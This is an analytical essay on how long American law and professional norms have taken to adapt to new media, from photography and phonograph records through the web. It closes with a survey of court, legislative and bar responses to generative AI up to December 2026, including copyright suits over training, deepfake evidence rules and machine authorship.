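Rosenblatt and Singer's figures for six music technologies are the closest thing to a dataset on how long law takes to adapt to new media. They measure settlement lag, the time from the year a technology could bring music to a mass audience to the last significant change in the law. Rosenblatt applies the same method to photocopying in an article for the Copyright Clearance Center.

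| Technology | Start | Last legal change | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1901, volume production | Sound recording statute, 1971 | 70 |
| Radio | 1924, AT&T's network | Digital performance right, 1995 | 71 |
| Photocopying | 1959, Xerox 914 | *Texaco*, 1995 | 36 |
| Home taping | 1966, Philips radio recorder | *Sony v. Universal*, 1984 | 18 |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | *MP3tunes*, 2011 | 12 |
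| Streaming | 2001, first licensed services | Music Modernization Act, 2018 | 17 |
| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | *Viacom v. YouTube*, 2013 | 8 |

The mean of the seven lags is about 33 years and the median is 18. The mean is much higher because phonograph records and radio account for 141 of the 232 years in the last column.

This list gives only one lag for each technology, although most raised several legal questions. For phonograph records and radio, Rosenblatt and Singer use the question that took longest to answer. The list omits the songwriters' questions, which were answered in 8 years for records and one year for radio. This makes the law's response to the early technologies look slower than it would if every question counted.

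### Each question separately

The next table covers the main American legal questions and professional norms from photography to the web. If a rule already applied to the new medium when it arrived, the first-response lag is zero. The figures in brackets are settlement lags calculated with another reasonable end date.

| Question | Law or norm | Mass-medium date | First-response lag | Settlement lag |
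|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs as evidence | Law | about 1860 | 0 | 21 (116) |
| Copyright in photographs | Law | about 1860 | 5 | 61 (24) |
| People's pictures in advertisements (New York) | Law | 1888 | 14 | 15 |
| Songwriters' pay for records | Law | 1901 | 0 | 8 |
| Copyright in recordings | Law | 1901 | 70 | 70 (117) |
| Radio frequencies | Law | 1920 | 3 | 7 |
| Songs on the radio | Law | 1924 | 1 | 1 |
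| Records on AM and FM radio | Law | 1924 | 16 | 16 (at least 102) |
| Cameras in federal trials | Law | 1924 | 22 | 48 (at least 102) |
| Television in state trials | Law | about 1948 | 17 | 33 |
| Photocopying by libraries | Law | 1959 | 14 | 17 |
| Photocopying by copy shops | Law | 1959 | 32 | 37 |
| Photocopying by companies | Law | 1959 | 33 | 35 |
| Taping music at home | Law | 1966 | 18 | 26 (18) |
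| Websites' liability for users' posts | Law | 1995 | 0 | 2 (23) |
| Children's access to sexual material online | Law | 1995 | 1 | 30 (2) |
| Liability for file-sharing | Law | 1999 | 2 | 27 (12) |
| Songwriters' streaming royalties | Law | 2001 | 17 | 17 |
| Copyright in user uploads | Law | 2005 | 0 | 8 (at least 21) |
| Altered news pictures in print | Norm | late 1890s | about 50 | about 50 |
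| Broadcasters' limits on advertising | Norm | 1924 | 5 | 58 |
| Photography and radio in court (bar) | Norm | 1924 | 13 | 58 |
| Television in court (bar) | Norm | about 1948 | 4 | 34 |
| Librarians' copying for readers | Norm | 1959 | 0 | 17 |
| Teachers' copying for classes | Norm | 1959 | 17 | 17 |
| Lawyers' secret recording (bar) | Norm | 1963 | 11 | 38 (at least 63) |
| Digitally altered news pictures | Norm | 1990 | 1 | 14 |
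| Lawyers' email (bar) | Norm | 1995 | 4 | 22 |
| Correcting online news stories | Norm | 1995 | 19 | 19 |

The median first-response lag is 14 years for the legal questions and 8 for the professional norms. The median settlement lag is 21 years for law and 28 for norms. Professions seem to have responded somewhat sooner than courts and legislatures, then kept changing their rules for longer. This finding is weak because it rests on only ten norms, and dating a few events differently could make the pattern disappear.

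Several of these dates are judgement calls, including the date when the question of cameras in federal trials was settled. The 1946 ban covered criminal cases. According to the federal courts' *History of Cameras in Courts*, the judges' policy-making body adopted a wider ban in 1972 that also covered civil cases. Treating that ban as the settlement gives a lag of 48 years. But the Congressional Research Service's *Video Broadcasting from the Federal Courts* dates the first House bill to allow cameras to 1937, and notes that members of Congress have regularly introduced such bills since the mid-1990s. If those bills mean that the question is still open, the lag is at least 102 years. Records on the radio raise the same difficulty.

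### The bar's four answers

Comparing a court's decision on photocopying with a press photographers' code mixes differences between institutions with differences between periods. Looking only at the American Bar Association (ABA) partly avoids this problem, because the ABA answered questions about four technologies over more than 60 years.

The ABA took 13 years to first respond to photography and radio in court, about 4 for television in court, 11 for secret recording and 4 for email. These lags don't fall steadily, and the two short ones are easy to explain, since the ABA only had to extend an existing ban to cover television, and its response to email approved what most lawyers were already doing.

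The ABA's settlement lags of 58, 34, 38 and 22 years come closer to a steady decline, but they are little evidence that the ABA adapted faster over time. The first two both end in 1982, when the ABA relaxed its ban on cameras, so television's lag is shorter only because television arrived later. The other two are 38 years for secret recording and 22 for email. As of 2026, the email lag could not be longer than 31 years because no more time than that had passed, and it may grow if the ABA revises its advice again.

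The ABA's dates are also a better guide to the whole profession for the camera ban than for the ban on secret recording. NYCLA, a New York lawyers' association, recounts that the federal judiciary and every state except Colorado and Texas adopted the camera ban. New York's legislature passed its own ban on filming and broadcasting most court proceedings in 1952, the same year the ABA added television to its camera ban. Only 16 states adopted the ABA's ban on secret recording.

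### Have the lags shrunk?

Rosenblatt and Singer conclude that the lags have shortened. In the list of seven technologies, the average lag is about 70 years for phonograph records and radio, 27 for photocopying and home taping, and 12 for the three online technologies. They warn against drawing conclusions from so few cases and say that legal change depends heavily on particular events, such as lawsuits and lobbying. But they still consider the pattern "clear, if rough".

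A larger problem is *right truncation*, the bias that arises because recent technologies have not existed long enough to show long lags. YouTube launched in 2005, so no lag measured from that date can exceed 21 years in 2026. The limit is 25 years for streaming and 27 for Napster, but 102 for radio and 125 for phonograph records. A question that takes 70 years to settle can therefore appear in the data for radio or records, but not yet for the three newer technologies.

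This bias could produce much of the apparent decline even if law had not sped up. Suppose every technology had an equal chance of each of the seven lags in the first table. For technologies from 1901, all seven lags would have ended by 2026, averaging 33 years. For technologies from 2005, only the lags of 8, 12, 17 and 18 years would have ended, averaging just under 14. The actual average for the three online technologies is about 12.

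It is fairer to compare the technologies at the same age, so the table below shows what someone using Rosenblatt and Singer's method would have found 21 years after each one became a mass medium.

| Technology | Year of the count | Last legal change by then | Lag at that point | Lag in the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph records | 1922 | 1909 Copyright Act | 8 | 70 |
| Radio | 1945 | *Whiteman*, 1940 | 16 | 71 |
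| Photocopying | 1980 | 1976 Copyright Act | 17 | 36 |
| Home taping | 1987 | *Sony*, 1984 | 18 | 18 |
| Digital files | 2020 | *MP3tunes*, 2011 | 12 | 12 |
| Streaming | 2022 | Music Modernization Act, 2018 | 17 | 17 |
| User uploads | 2026 | *Viacom*, 2013 | 8 | 8 |

If measured in 1922, the lag for phonograph records would have been 8 years, the same as YouTube's now. When the seven technologies are compared at the same age, their lags are all between 8 and 18 years, with no downward trend. The lags for phonograph records, radio and photocopying are long only because Congress and the courts made further changes later.

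Record companies still had no copyright of their own in 1922, so Rosenblatt and Singer could reply that the law on records was plainly unfinished. But copyright owners still want stricter rules on user uploads. If Congress eventually acts, YouTube's lag will grow as the phonograph's did; otherwise it will stay at 8 years and the decline will have been real.

### Other start and end dates

Even without truncation, the averages depend on some debatable dates. Each row below makes one change to the list of seven, except the last, which replaces all the settlement lags.

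| Change to the list | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 18 |
| Radio still unsettled (at least 102 years) | at least 38 | 18 |
| Radio settled by *Whiteman* in 1940 (16 years) | 25 | 17 |
| EU law on uploads, to 2019 (14 years) | 34 | 18 |
| EU law on uploads, to 2024 (19 years) | 35 | 19 |
| Digital files settled in 2026 (27 years) | 35 | 27 |
| Home taping settled in 1992 (26 years) | 34 | 26 |
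| British copyright in records, 1911 (10 years) | 25 | 17 |
| Streaming counted from 2011 (7 years) | 32 | 18 |
| First responses instead of settlement | 5 | 1 |

To support 1995 as the end of radio's lag, Rosenblatt and Singer cite surveys in which AM and FM radio's share of Americans' audio listening time fell from 51% in 2014 to 36% in 2024. But Houghton (2026), in *58 Music Icons Demand Action As $300M US Royalty Cut Looms*, reported in July that Gene Simmons of Kiss and 57 other artists had urged Congress to pass the bill that would make AM and FM stations pay royalties on recordings. If radio is a censored case, meaning its lag has not ended, the calculated mean is only a minimum. The median stays at 18 because radio is in the upper half of the list either way.

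Using European instead of American law for user uploads barely changes the average lags, but it affects the trend more. From home taping onwards, the lags become 18, 12, 17 and either 14 or 19 years, so the decline stops with a technology from 1966. Rosenblatt and Singer use the American figure in their main list, but they also report both European ones, the first measured to the 2019 directive and the second to 2024, when the last country adopted it.

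Counting the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* has a larger effect. It makes the lag for digital files 27 years, longer than the 18 Rosenblatt and Singer give for home taping, and raises the median of the whole list from 18 to 27. They cite only the earlier appeals court ruling in that case, but the Supreme Court's decision seems to meet their own test of a significant legal development because it changes who is liable for file-sharing. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make lawsuits over users' infringement harder to win against online platforms, AI companies and shopping sites as well as internet providers, and suggests ways Congress could respond.

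Different start dates for streaming and home taping would strengthen the trend. Rosenblatt and Singer count streaming from 2001, but they also say that slow connections and unfamiliar subscriptions limited its popularity for a decade, and that rapid growth began with Spotify's American launch in 2011. By their own mass-medium rule, 2011 is arguably the better date, and using it would cut streaming's lag from 17 years to 7. Home taping's lag would grow to 37 years if counted from 1947, when Americans could first buy reel-to-reel recorders for the home, but those machines were bulky and never reached a mass market.

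An end date can also mark when the parties lost interest. Rosenblatt and Singer observe that copyright owners often stop pressing for legal changes once their income has moved to a newer technology. By 1984, when the Supreme Court decided *Sony*, record companies were already selling CDs, which most people could not record on at home.

First responses from courts and legislators, by contrast, came about as quickly for phonograph records and radio as for the web, and were slow mainly for machines that let people make their own copies. The first authoritative ruling on any of a technology's copyright questions came within two years for phonograph records (0 years), radio (1), digital files (2), and streaming and user uploads (0), but took 14 years for photocopying and 18 for home taping. Congress had already written rules for on-demand streaming in 1995 and for uploads in 1998, years before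 the services in the list opened.

The longer list of legal questions gives much the same result. The figures in the table below are settlement lags, except for the number of questions and the column on first responses.

| When the medium reached the public | Legal questions | Median first-response lag | Median settlement lag | Settled within 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860–1924 | 9 | 5 | 16 | 6 |
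| 1948–1966 | 5 | 18 | 33 | 1 |
| 1995–2005 | 5 | 1 | 17 | 3 |

The simplest effect of truncation doesn't apply to the last column, because every medium in the table is at least 21 years old. The column can still change if Congress or a court reopens one of the online questions. The medians can also depend heavily on a single case. Treating records on the radio as unsettled raises the earliest group's median settlement lag from 16 years to 21, and ignoring *Cox* lowers the online group's from 17 to 12.

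The figures support only part of the trend, the fall in lags from the middle of the twentieth century to the web. Americans got a first answer to most online questions within two years, but had waited at least 14 years for every answer in the middle group. Online questions also seem to have settled faster than those about photocopying, home taping and televised trials, although that is less certain. The figures do not show law speeding up over the whole period since 1860, because the web's questions took about as long to settle as those about early photography, records and radio. They also do not support Marchant's prediction that the delay should be growing.

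## Why some questions were settled in years and others in decades

Congress took seven years to settle who could use a radio frequency, but after a century it has still not made AM and FM stations pay performers. Both questions involved the same legislature and the same industry, so the speed of the technology and the general slowness of American government cannot explain the difference. Five other explanations each fit some of the cases: opponents who could block a statute, an analogy that let courts act without the legislature, a breakdown that made delay harmful, a private body that made a rule workable, and a newer technology that ended the dispute.

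### Interests that can block a statute

*Digital Copyright* (Litman, 2001) explains why American copyright statutes depend heavily on who objects to them. For about a century, Congress has encouraged the affected industries to negotiate changes among themselves and bring it the text. By the 1920s, those industries would unite to block any bill that skipped this step. No industry will support a bill that leaves it worse off than it is under existing law, so negotiators need gains to share, and they usually find them by disadvantaging people outside the negotiations.

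Congress's habit of letting private interests negotiate copyright law began in 1905. Senators thought it improper to authorise a conference of those interests, but they told the Librarian of Congress that they would be delighted if he called one. He invited authors, composers and publishers, but not the makers of piano rolls, phonographs or films. The manufacturers fought the conference's bill until 1908, when a songwriters' representative suggested direct talks. Those talks produced the compulsory licence, and Congress passed the resulting bill within a month of its introduction.

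Film companies reached a deal even faster. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a film of *Ben Hur* infringed the copyright in the novel. In January 1912 the companies got a bill introduced to limit their liability, and by March they had settled their differences with the theatre industry. Agreement was much harder to reach once radio arrived. Broadcasters walked out of copyright talks in 1925 after a quarrel with the songwriters' society ASCAP, then helped defeat the bill that the talks produced.

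Record piracy and radio airplay are a good test of this explanation, because the record companies wanted rights over both. Congress passed the 1971 act against piracy eight months after a senator introduced a version that left out airplay. It has never passed a right to payment for airplay, which broadcasters oppose.

But Congress can act quickly even when a bill has strong opponents. The 1998 law on online copyright affected film studios, record companies, telephone companies, libraries and internet services, and Congress still passed it about three years after the web reached the public. Litman attributes this partly to a legal argument. Copyright owners claimed that, under existing law, a computer infringed copyright whenever it held part of a work in memory. If they were right, internet companies faced enormous damages, so many accepted the owners' scheme in return for exemptions. Broadcasters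 faced no such risk, because courts had let them play records for free since 1940. Industries that can block a bill seem to bargain only when they also need the law to change.

### Analogies and lawsuits

Courts can act without the industries' agreement if an old rule fits the new technology. Radio stations clearly "performed" songs, so judges took only a year or so to decide that the stations owed songwriters money. Photocopying was harder because it resembled both a scholar copying by hand and a publisher printing an edition, and the judges in the library case were closely divided. Depoorter (2009), in *Technology and Uncertainty*, argues that breakthrough technologies often cause this problem, even where copyright's rules are fairly clear.

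However, most of the delay over copying machines came before any judge had to choose an analogy.

| Question | Years before the lawsuit | Years from lawsuit to first response | First-response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopying by libraries | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Photocopying by companies | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Taping at home | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| File-sharing (Napster) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the three cases about copying machines, 45 of the 65 years passed before anyone brought the lawsuit that settled the question. Publishers may have delayed suing partly because the law was unclear, but people who copied in private were also hard to find, and each copy was worth little. Napster was a single company with a public service, and record companies sued it within six months.

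A ruling based on a quick analogy may not last. In 1901 judges compared recordings to music boxes and ruled against the songwriters at once, but Congress reversed the result eight years later. Judges also have some choice about which comparison to make, and an analogy may look obvious only after a court has adopted it. Jones contrasts two Supreme Court decisions from 2014. In one, the justices treated smartphones as different from other things people carry because they are so central to private life. In the other, they treated a service that used small antennas to stream television programmes as a version of older systems that the law already covered.

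### Breakdowns and scandals

Streaming royalties show the effect of a breakdown especially well, because a blanket licence for compositions failed in 2006 but passed in 2018. According to Rosenblatt and Singer, on-demand streaming brought in less than a tenth of the industry's revenue in the early 2010s, so few people complained about missing payments. In 2015 the Copyright Office called the licensing system "administratively daunting—if not Sisyphean". Spotify settled with the music publishers' association the next year, but several publishers refused the terms and sued. The publishers' association and the streaming services' trade group then worked out the 2018 legislation together.

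A crisis speeds up legislation mainly when it hurts the people who could otherwise block it. Radio interference hurt the established stations, and the streaming lawsuits threatened the services that would have to pay for a new system. Home taping caused a crisis for the record industry, and American record revenue fell by 20% after inflation in 1979, the worst downturn since the early 1950s. But the electronics manufacturers were losing nothing from home taping, and they defeated the bills for a levy on recorders and tape.

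### Licensing bodies and guidelines

A court's ruling is easier to accept if people have a practical way to obey it. Radio stations could obey by buying a blanket licence from ASCAP, but no comparable body could license everyone who taped music at home.

But private arrangements can also postpone a legal answer. The Harry Fox Agency, which licensed compositions for record companies, began doing the same for streaming services in 2001. It and similar firms had to process mostly the same tracks separately for every service, but they made the old law tolerable for more than a decade, which probably reduced the pressure to replace it. The librarians' agreement of 1935 had a similar effect, and for 33 years no publisher sued a library over photocopying. The major record companies likewise made deals with YouTube and did not test its liability in court, but Viacom did.

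A licensing body therefore helps people work under a rule, but it does not reliably speed up the rule's adoption. Private deals may even explain why some questions were settled quickly, if the parties stopped asking for changes because they were being paid.

### Replacement by a newer technology

Music downloads fit Rosenblatt and Singer's point that copyright owners lose interest in a legal fight once their income has moved elsewhere. Spotify reached the United States in 2011, the year of the court ruling on online lockers. By 2016 streaming revenue had grown more than fivefold and download revenue had fallen by almost half, so a further ruling on downloads was worth much less. By contrast, nothing had replaced phonograph records by 1971 and their sales were still growing, so record companies had good reason to keep asking for a copyright.

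The explanation is weaker for cassettes, which Rosenblatt and Singer treat as the first clear example. Their figures show that sales of recorded cassettes overtook vinyl in 1984, the year of the *Sony* decision, and stayed ahead of compact discs until 1990. They cite a September 1985 report of a new home-taping bill in the Senate, so the record companies were evidently still fighting after the decision, though they later lost interest. Their trade association eventually said that copying music onto a cassette was okay if it was not for commercial purposes, but it never said this was legal.

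A newer technology reduces what the parties can gain from a dispute over an older one, but an old claim may still be worth a billion dollars. Record companies pursued the internet provider Cox over file-sharing all the way to the Supreme Court, long after streaming had become their main source of income. They have also kept asking AM and FM radio stations for payment as radio's audience has shrunk.

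### Professional norms

Professional bodies can make rules without a legislature, so outside interests have less chance to block them. They responded most quickly by treating new technologies like familiar ones. The American Bar Association compared email to letters and telephone calls, and press photographers applied their existing standard of accuracy to digital pictures.

Scandal fits as an explanation for the bar's rules on cameras in court, which followed the Hauptmann trial, and on secret recording, which followed Watergate. It fits less well for news photographs. The faked "composographs" of 1925 led to no national rule, and press photographers did not issue their statement on digital manipulation until nine years after *National Geographic* moved a pyramid in a photograph.

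The other three explanations add little. Members of a profession can resist change, as the ABA's governing body did when it voted to keep the camera ban in 1979, but that is a dispute within the profession. A guideline is itself a professional norm, so it can hardly explain why the norm appeared. Newer technology usually raised new questions for professions instead of ending old ones. None of the five explains why journalists took 19 years to write specific guidance on correcting online stories, since they already had a general duty to correct mistakes.

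### How delay changes the rule

The five explanations treat delay as a wait for the law. Depoorter argues that what people do during the wait also shapes the law they eventually get, in three ways. Users come to see a new practice as normal, so a later ban feels like a loss. Copyright owners protect themselves with technical locks, which users learn to break. Courts hesitate and leave the question to Congress, where organised interests have more influence and a compromise may take years.

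The first effect was visible in 1973, when librarians' long practice of making single copies counted in their favour. Businesses can also get used to a free practice, and the National Association of Broadcasters now calls the proposed royalty on airplay a "performance tax". The second effect appeared in the music market, where the main download stores sold encrypted files until about 2009.

The evidence on courts is more mixed. New York's judges left advertising photographs to the state legislature in 1902, and the Supreme Court left recorded songs to Congress in 1908. Both legislatures acted within about a year. Photocopying supports Depoorter's argument better. The judges in the library case hoped Congress would settle the matter, but the 1976 act left companies uncertain for another 18 years.

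### National legal culture

Jones disputes the assumption that some technologies are so exceptional that they force the law to change. If that were true, she argues, the same technology should put similar pressure on the law wherever it appears, but she finds no such pattern. The German state of Hesse passed a law on automated data processing in 1970, and Sweden, West Germany and France had national laws by 1978. In the United States, a federal committee recommended broad legislation in 1973, but the Privacy Act of 1974 covered only records held by federal agencies. Jones suggests that Americans were more inclined to see computers as a cure for bias, corruption and waste.

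Her most striking example is the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it. Canada's patent law used almost identical wording, but the country's Supreme Court refused a patent in 2002 because it did not accept that a higher animal was a composition of matter.

These contrasts are good evidence that a technology does not dictate the legal answer. They are weaker evidence of what does, because "legal culture" is broad enough to fit almost any result after the fact. Legal culture also explains some cases better than others. Ideas about dignity probably help explain why France protected people in photographs so early, but Britain's early copyright in recordings owed more to a treaty and the absence of broadcasters. Jones herself accepts that it is still useful to ask whether a particular technology caused a particular legal change.

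### The case for waiting

Some delay may be deliberate and sensible. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, an American Enterprise Institute post opposing hasty AI laws, borrows the idea of a *real option* from finance. Being able to delay an investment is valuable to a company because it may learn more before it invests. Regulators can also wait, so a new rule should bring enough benefit to outweigh the flexibility they lose by adopting it.

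Suppose, for example, that a rule has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 8 units of harm. Adopting it now does 1 unit of net good on average. If regulators can wait until they know which it will be, and adopt it only if it helps, the average rises to 5. Waiting is then better if the delay does less than 4 units of harm. The advantage of waiting shrinks if a bad rule is easy to repeal, or if regulators learn nothing by waiting.

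American statutes have often been hard to correct. The two-cent royalty on recorded songs lasted nearly 70 years, and the radio law of 1912 was still in force when broadcasting outgrew it. Both examples support caution about writing details into law early. Professional bodies can experiment more easily because they can withdraw their own rules, although the ABA took 27 years to drop its ban on secret recording.

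Waiting also has drawbacks that are easy to miss in the finance comparison. Rinehart acknowledges that a regulator's flexibility creates uncertainty for the businesses that use a technology. He answers the objection that waiting is too risky by arguing that existing laws and agencies can deal with many harms in the meantime. That was partly true of recordings, which some states protected from copying long before Congress did. But a legislature's options can also get worse while it waits, as they did once there were radio stations to oppose a copyright in recordings.

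## What institutions have done about generative AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had roughly 100 million users about two months later. This makes 2022 a fairly clear date for when *generative AI* (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) became a mass medium. Courts, legislatures and professions have since given first answers to most of the early questions about it, but they have settled very few.

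| Question | First response | First-response lag | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI on copyrighted works (US) | Trial court ruling, 2025 | 3 | One appellate ruling, many cases pending |
| Whether a model contains copies (England and Germany) | Trial court rulings, 2025 | 3 | The two trial courts gave opposite answers |
| Machines as authors (US) | Existing law | 0 | Appeals court confirmed the old rule in 2025 |
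| Deepfakes as evidence (US federal courts) | Existing rule | 0 | New rule drafted but not proposed |
| AI conclusions offered without an expert (US federal courts) | None | at least 4 | Draft rule under study |
| General-purpose AI models (EU) | AI Act, 2024 | 2 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| High-risk AI systems (EU) | AI Act, 2024 | 2 | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| "Nudification" apps (EU) | Amendment, 2026 | 4 | Ban began in December 2026 |
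| Lawyers' use of AI (norm) | Bar opinion, 2024 | 2 | Advisory |
| AI in research papers (norm) | Journal policies, 2023 | 1 | Still changing |
| AI in news reports (norm) | Associated Press guidance, 2023 | 1 | Varies by newsroom |

The median first-response lag is two years, compared with one year for the legal questions about the web, but no lag in this table could be longer than four years. Settlement lags would mean little yet, because a rule that hasn't changed since 2024 may be settled or may just be new.

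### Training on copyrighted works

Copyright owners sued AI companies almost at once, whereas publishers waited nine years to sue over library photocopying. Programmers sued over GitHub's coding assistant a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. Artists and the picture agency Getty Images followed in early 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI that December. American copyright owners had filed over 70 suits by the end of 2025, according to the Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*, and more than 90 by April 2026. Like Napster, the defendants were easy to find, and each had copied an enormous number of works.

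The companies' main defence is fair use. The first ruling on it came in a case that predates ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write *headnotes*, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. In 2020 it sued Ross Intelligence for using headnotes to train a rival search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas first left fair use to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind, decided the question himself and ruled against Ross. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, he stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, and he relied heavily on harm to the market. Ross wanted to compete with Westlaw, and its copying also harmed a potential market for data to train legal AI.

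The point about training data can be criticised as circular for the same reason as the *Texaco* ruling on photocopying, but a licensing market exists. The Copyright Clearance Center added AI rights to its annual company licences in 2024.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within two days of each other in June 2025. Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use for Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, to train its models on books. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection to teaching schoolchildren to write well. But he held that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of millions of pirated books.

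Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because a single person can use an AI model to produce countless competing works. According to the news site PYMNTS, he warned that training would not be fair use "in many circumstances". Meta won because the thirteen authors suing it had offered little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the result to "poor lawyering" (2026).

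Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The payment was for the pirated copies, since Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review his ruling. Late in 2025, record companies also settled with AI song generators in return for licences, Universal with Udio and Warner with both Udio and Suno. As with YouTube, such deals may postpone a legal answer.

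On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision against Ross in the first American appellate ruling on AI training. The judges held that Westlaw's headnotes were copyrightable and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. They treated the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

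Critics think the judges protected too much. Authors Alliance, in the full title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), says they got "merger" wrong. Merger is the doctrine that copyright does not cover a form of words when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Many one-sentence summaries of a legal rule plausibly fit that description. Ross's tool also never showed users the headnotes. As the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) points out, it produced only quotations from judicial opinions, which nobody owns.

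Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the opposite view for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Generative AI companies have some reason to worry, but Ross used a competitor's work to build a substitute for it, and a general chatbot is less obviously a substitute for any one book. The ruling also binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands, while most of the big AI cases are in California and New York. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Which judge will decide fair use next in AI copyright litigation* (2025) listed at least seven other cases with fair use filings or hearings due by November 2026, though such dates often slip.

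### Copies inside a model

European judges have had to decide whether something people cannot read can be a copy, which is closer to the old question about piano rolls. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training material well. Nobody can find a song or a picture by looking at the numbers.

The High Court in London ruled on 4 November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A week later a court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects songwriters' royalties. ChatGPT had reproduced most of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in reply to simple requests. The judges concluded that the lyrics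 were fixed in the model and the EU's copyright exception for automated analysis of texts did not cover this.

The facts differed, since GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics. But the judges also disagreed about what counts as a copy. The Munich court's view is closer to that of Justice Holmes, who thought in 1908 that a device that reproduced a tune should count as a copy. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred a case about Google's chatbot to the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind courts in every member state.

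### Works made by machines

Before ChatGPT came out, the US Copyright Office had refused to register a picture made without a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

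Thaler's claim was unusually easy to reject because he said that no human had created the picture. Most people who use an image generator write instructions, choose among the results and edit them. In 2023 the Copyright Office accepted a comic book's text and the arrangement of its pages, but not the individual pictures, which the author made with the image generator Midjourney. In 2025 the office concluded that instructions alone do not normally give a person enough control to be the author. Napoleon Sarony won his 1884 copyright case because he had chosen the pose, costume and lighting for his photograph of Oscar Wilde. Someone who types a request for a portrait makes some of the same choices, but leaves the software to carry them out.

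### AI conclusions as evidence

In American federal courts, an expert witness who relies on an AI tool must show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply when a non-expert presents the tool's conclusion, such as an employee who ran a face-recognition search but doesn't know how the system works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, worries that a party could use such a witness to avoid the reliability test for experts.

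The advisory committee began to consider AI in October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a draft Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. The judiciary's Standing Committee voted to publish the draft that June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The advisory committee wanted comments partly to find out whether a rule was necessary.

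More than 70 people and groups sent written comments on the rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Some thought the problem did not exist yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought it was already happening, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. Most commenters agreed that the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

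In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but decided not to publish the new version, and reported this to the Standing Committee in June. The redraft covers only AI. A party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system works, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to notify the other side in advance. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule was then more than three years from taking effect, even if the committee revived it.

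The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different fix in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He thinks most existing rules are adequate, but notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The testimony would be hearsay if a person had told the officer this. Bellin would widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, and judges could then use the existing hearsay exceptions to decide which statements to admit.

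The committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because its remedy for unreliable statements is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Robinson's lawyers made much the same argument about sunlight in the Howland case. Bellin's proposal would let judges apply rules they already know, but it also needs an amendment, so it might not take effect any sooner than Rule 707.

### Deepfakes

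A *deepfake* is an AI-made recording or picture that passes for a real one. To get a recording before an American jury, a party normally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, usually from a witness who recognises the scene or the voice. The committee has drafted a stricter test, Rule 901(c), for items challenged as deepfakes. The challenger would first have to offer evidence that could support a finding that the item is a deepfake. The party presenting the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

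If a man in a custody dispute offers a threatening voicemail today, a friend's sworn testimony that the voice is his wife's would probably be enough for a court to admit it. Under the draft, if the wife produced phone records showing no such call, the friend's testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because he could be honest and still have been fooled. The husband might need the original file or phone company records. American courts have accepted photographs on a witness's word since the 1880s, so the draft would be a larger change than its modest wording suggests.

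The committee has finished most of the drafting but has not proposed the rule. It plans to keep the text ready because deepfakes may spread faster than it can write a rule. It is waiting mainly because few judges have had to deal with deepfakes. In a Federal Judicial Center survey in early 2026, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied said that a party had challenged an item in their court as a deepfake. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that such a survey cannot count fakes that nobody questioned. He describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. The committee learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in the survey, and nobody has established that AI was involved.

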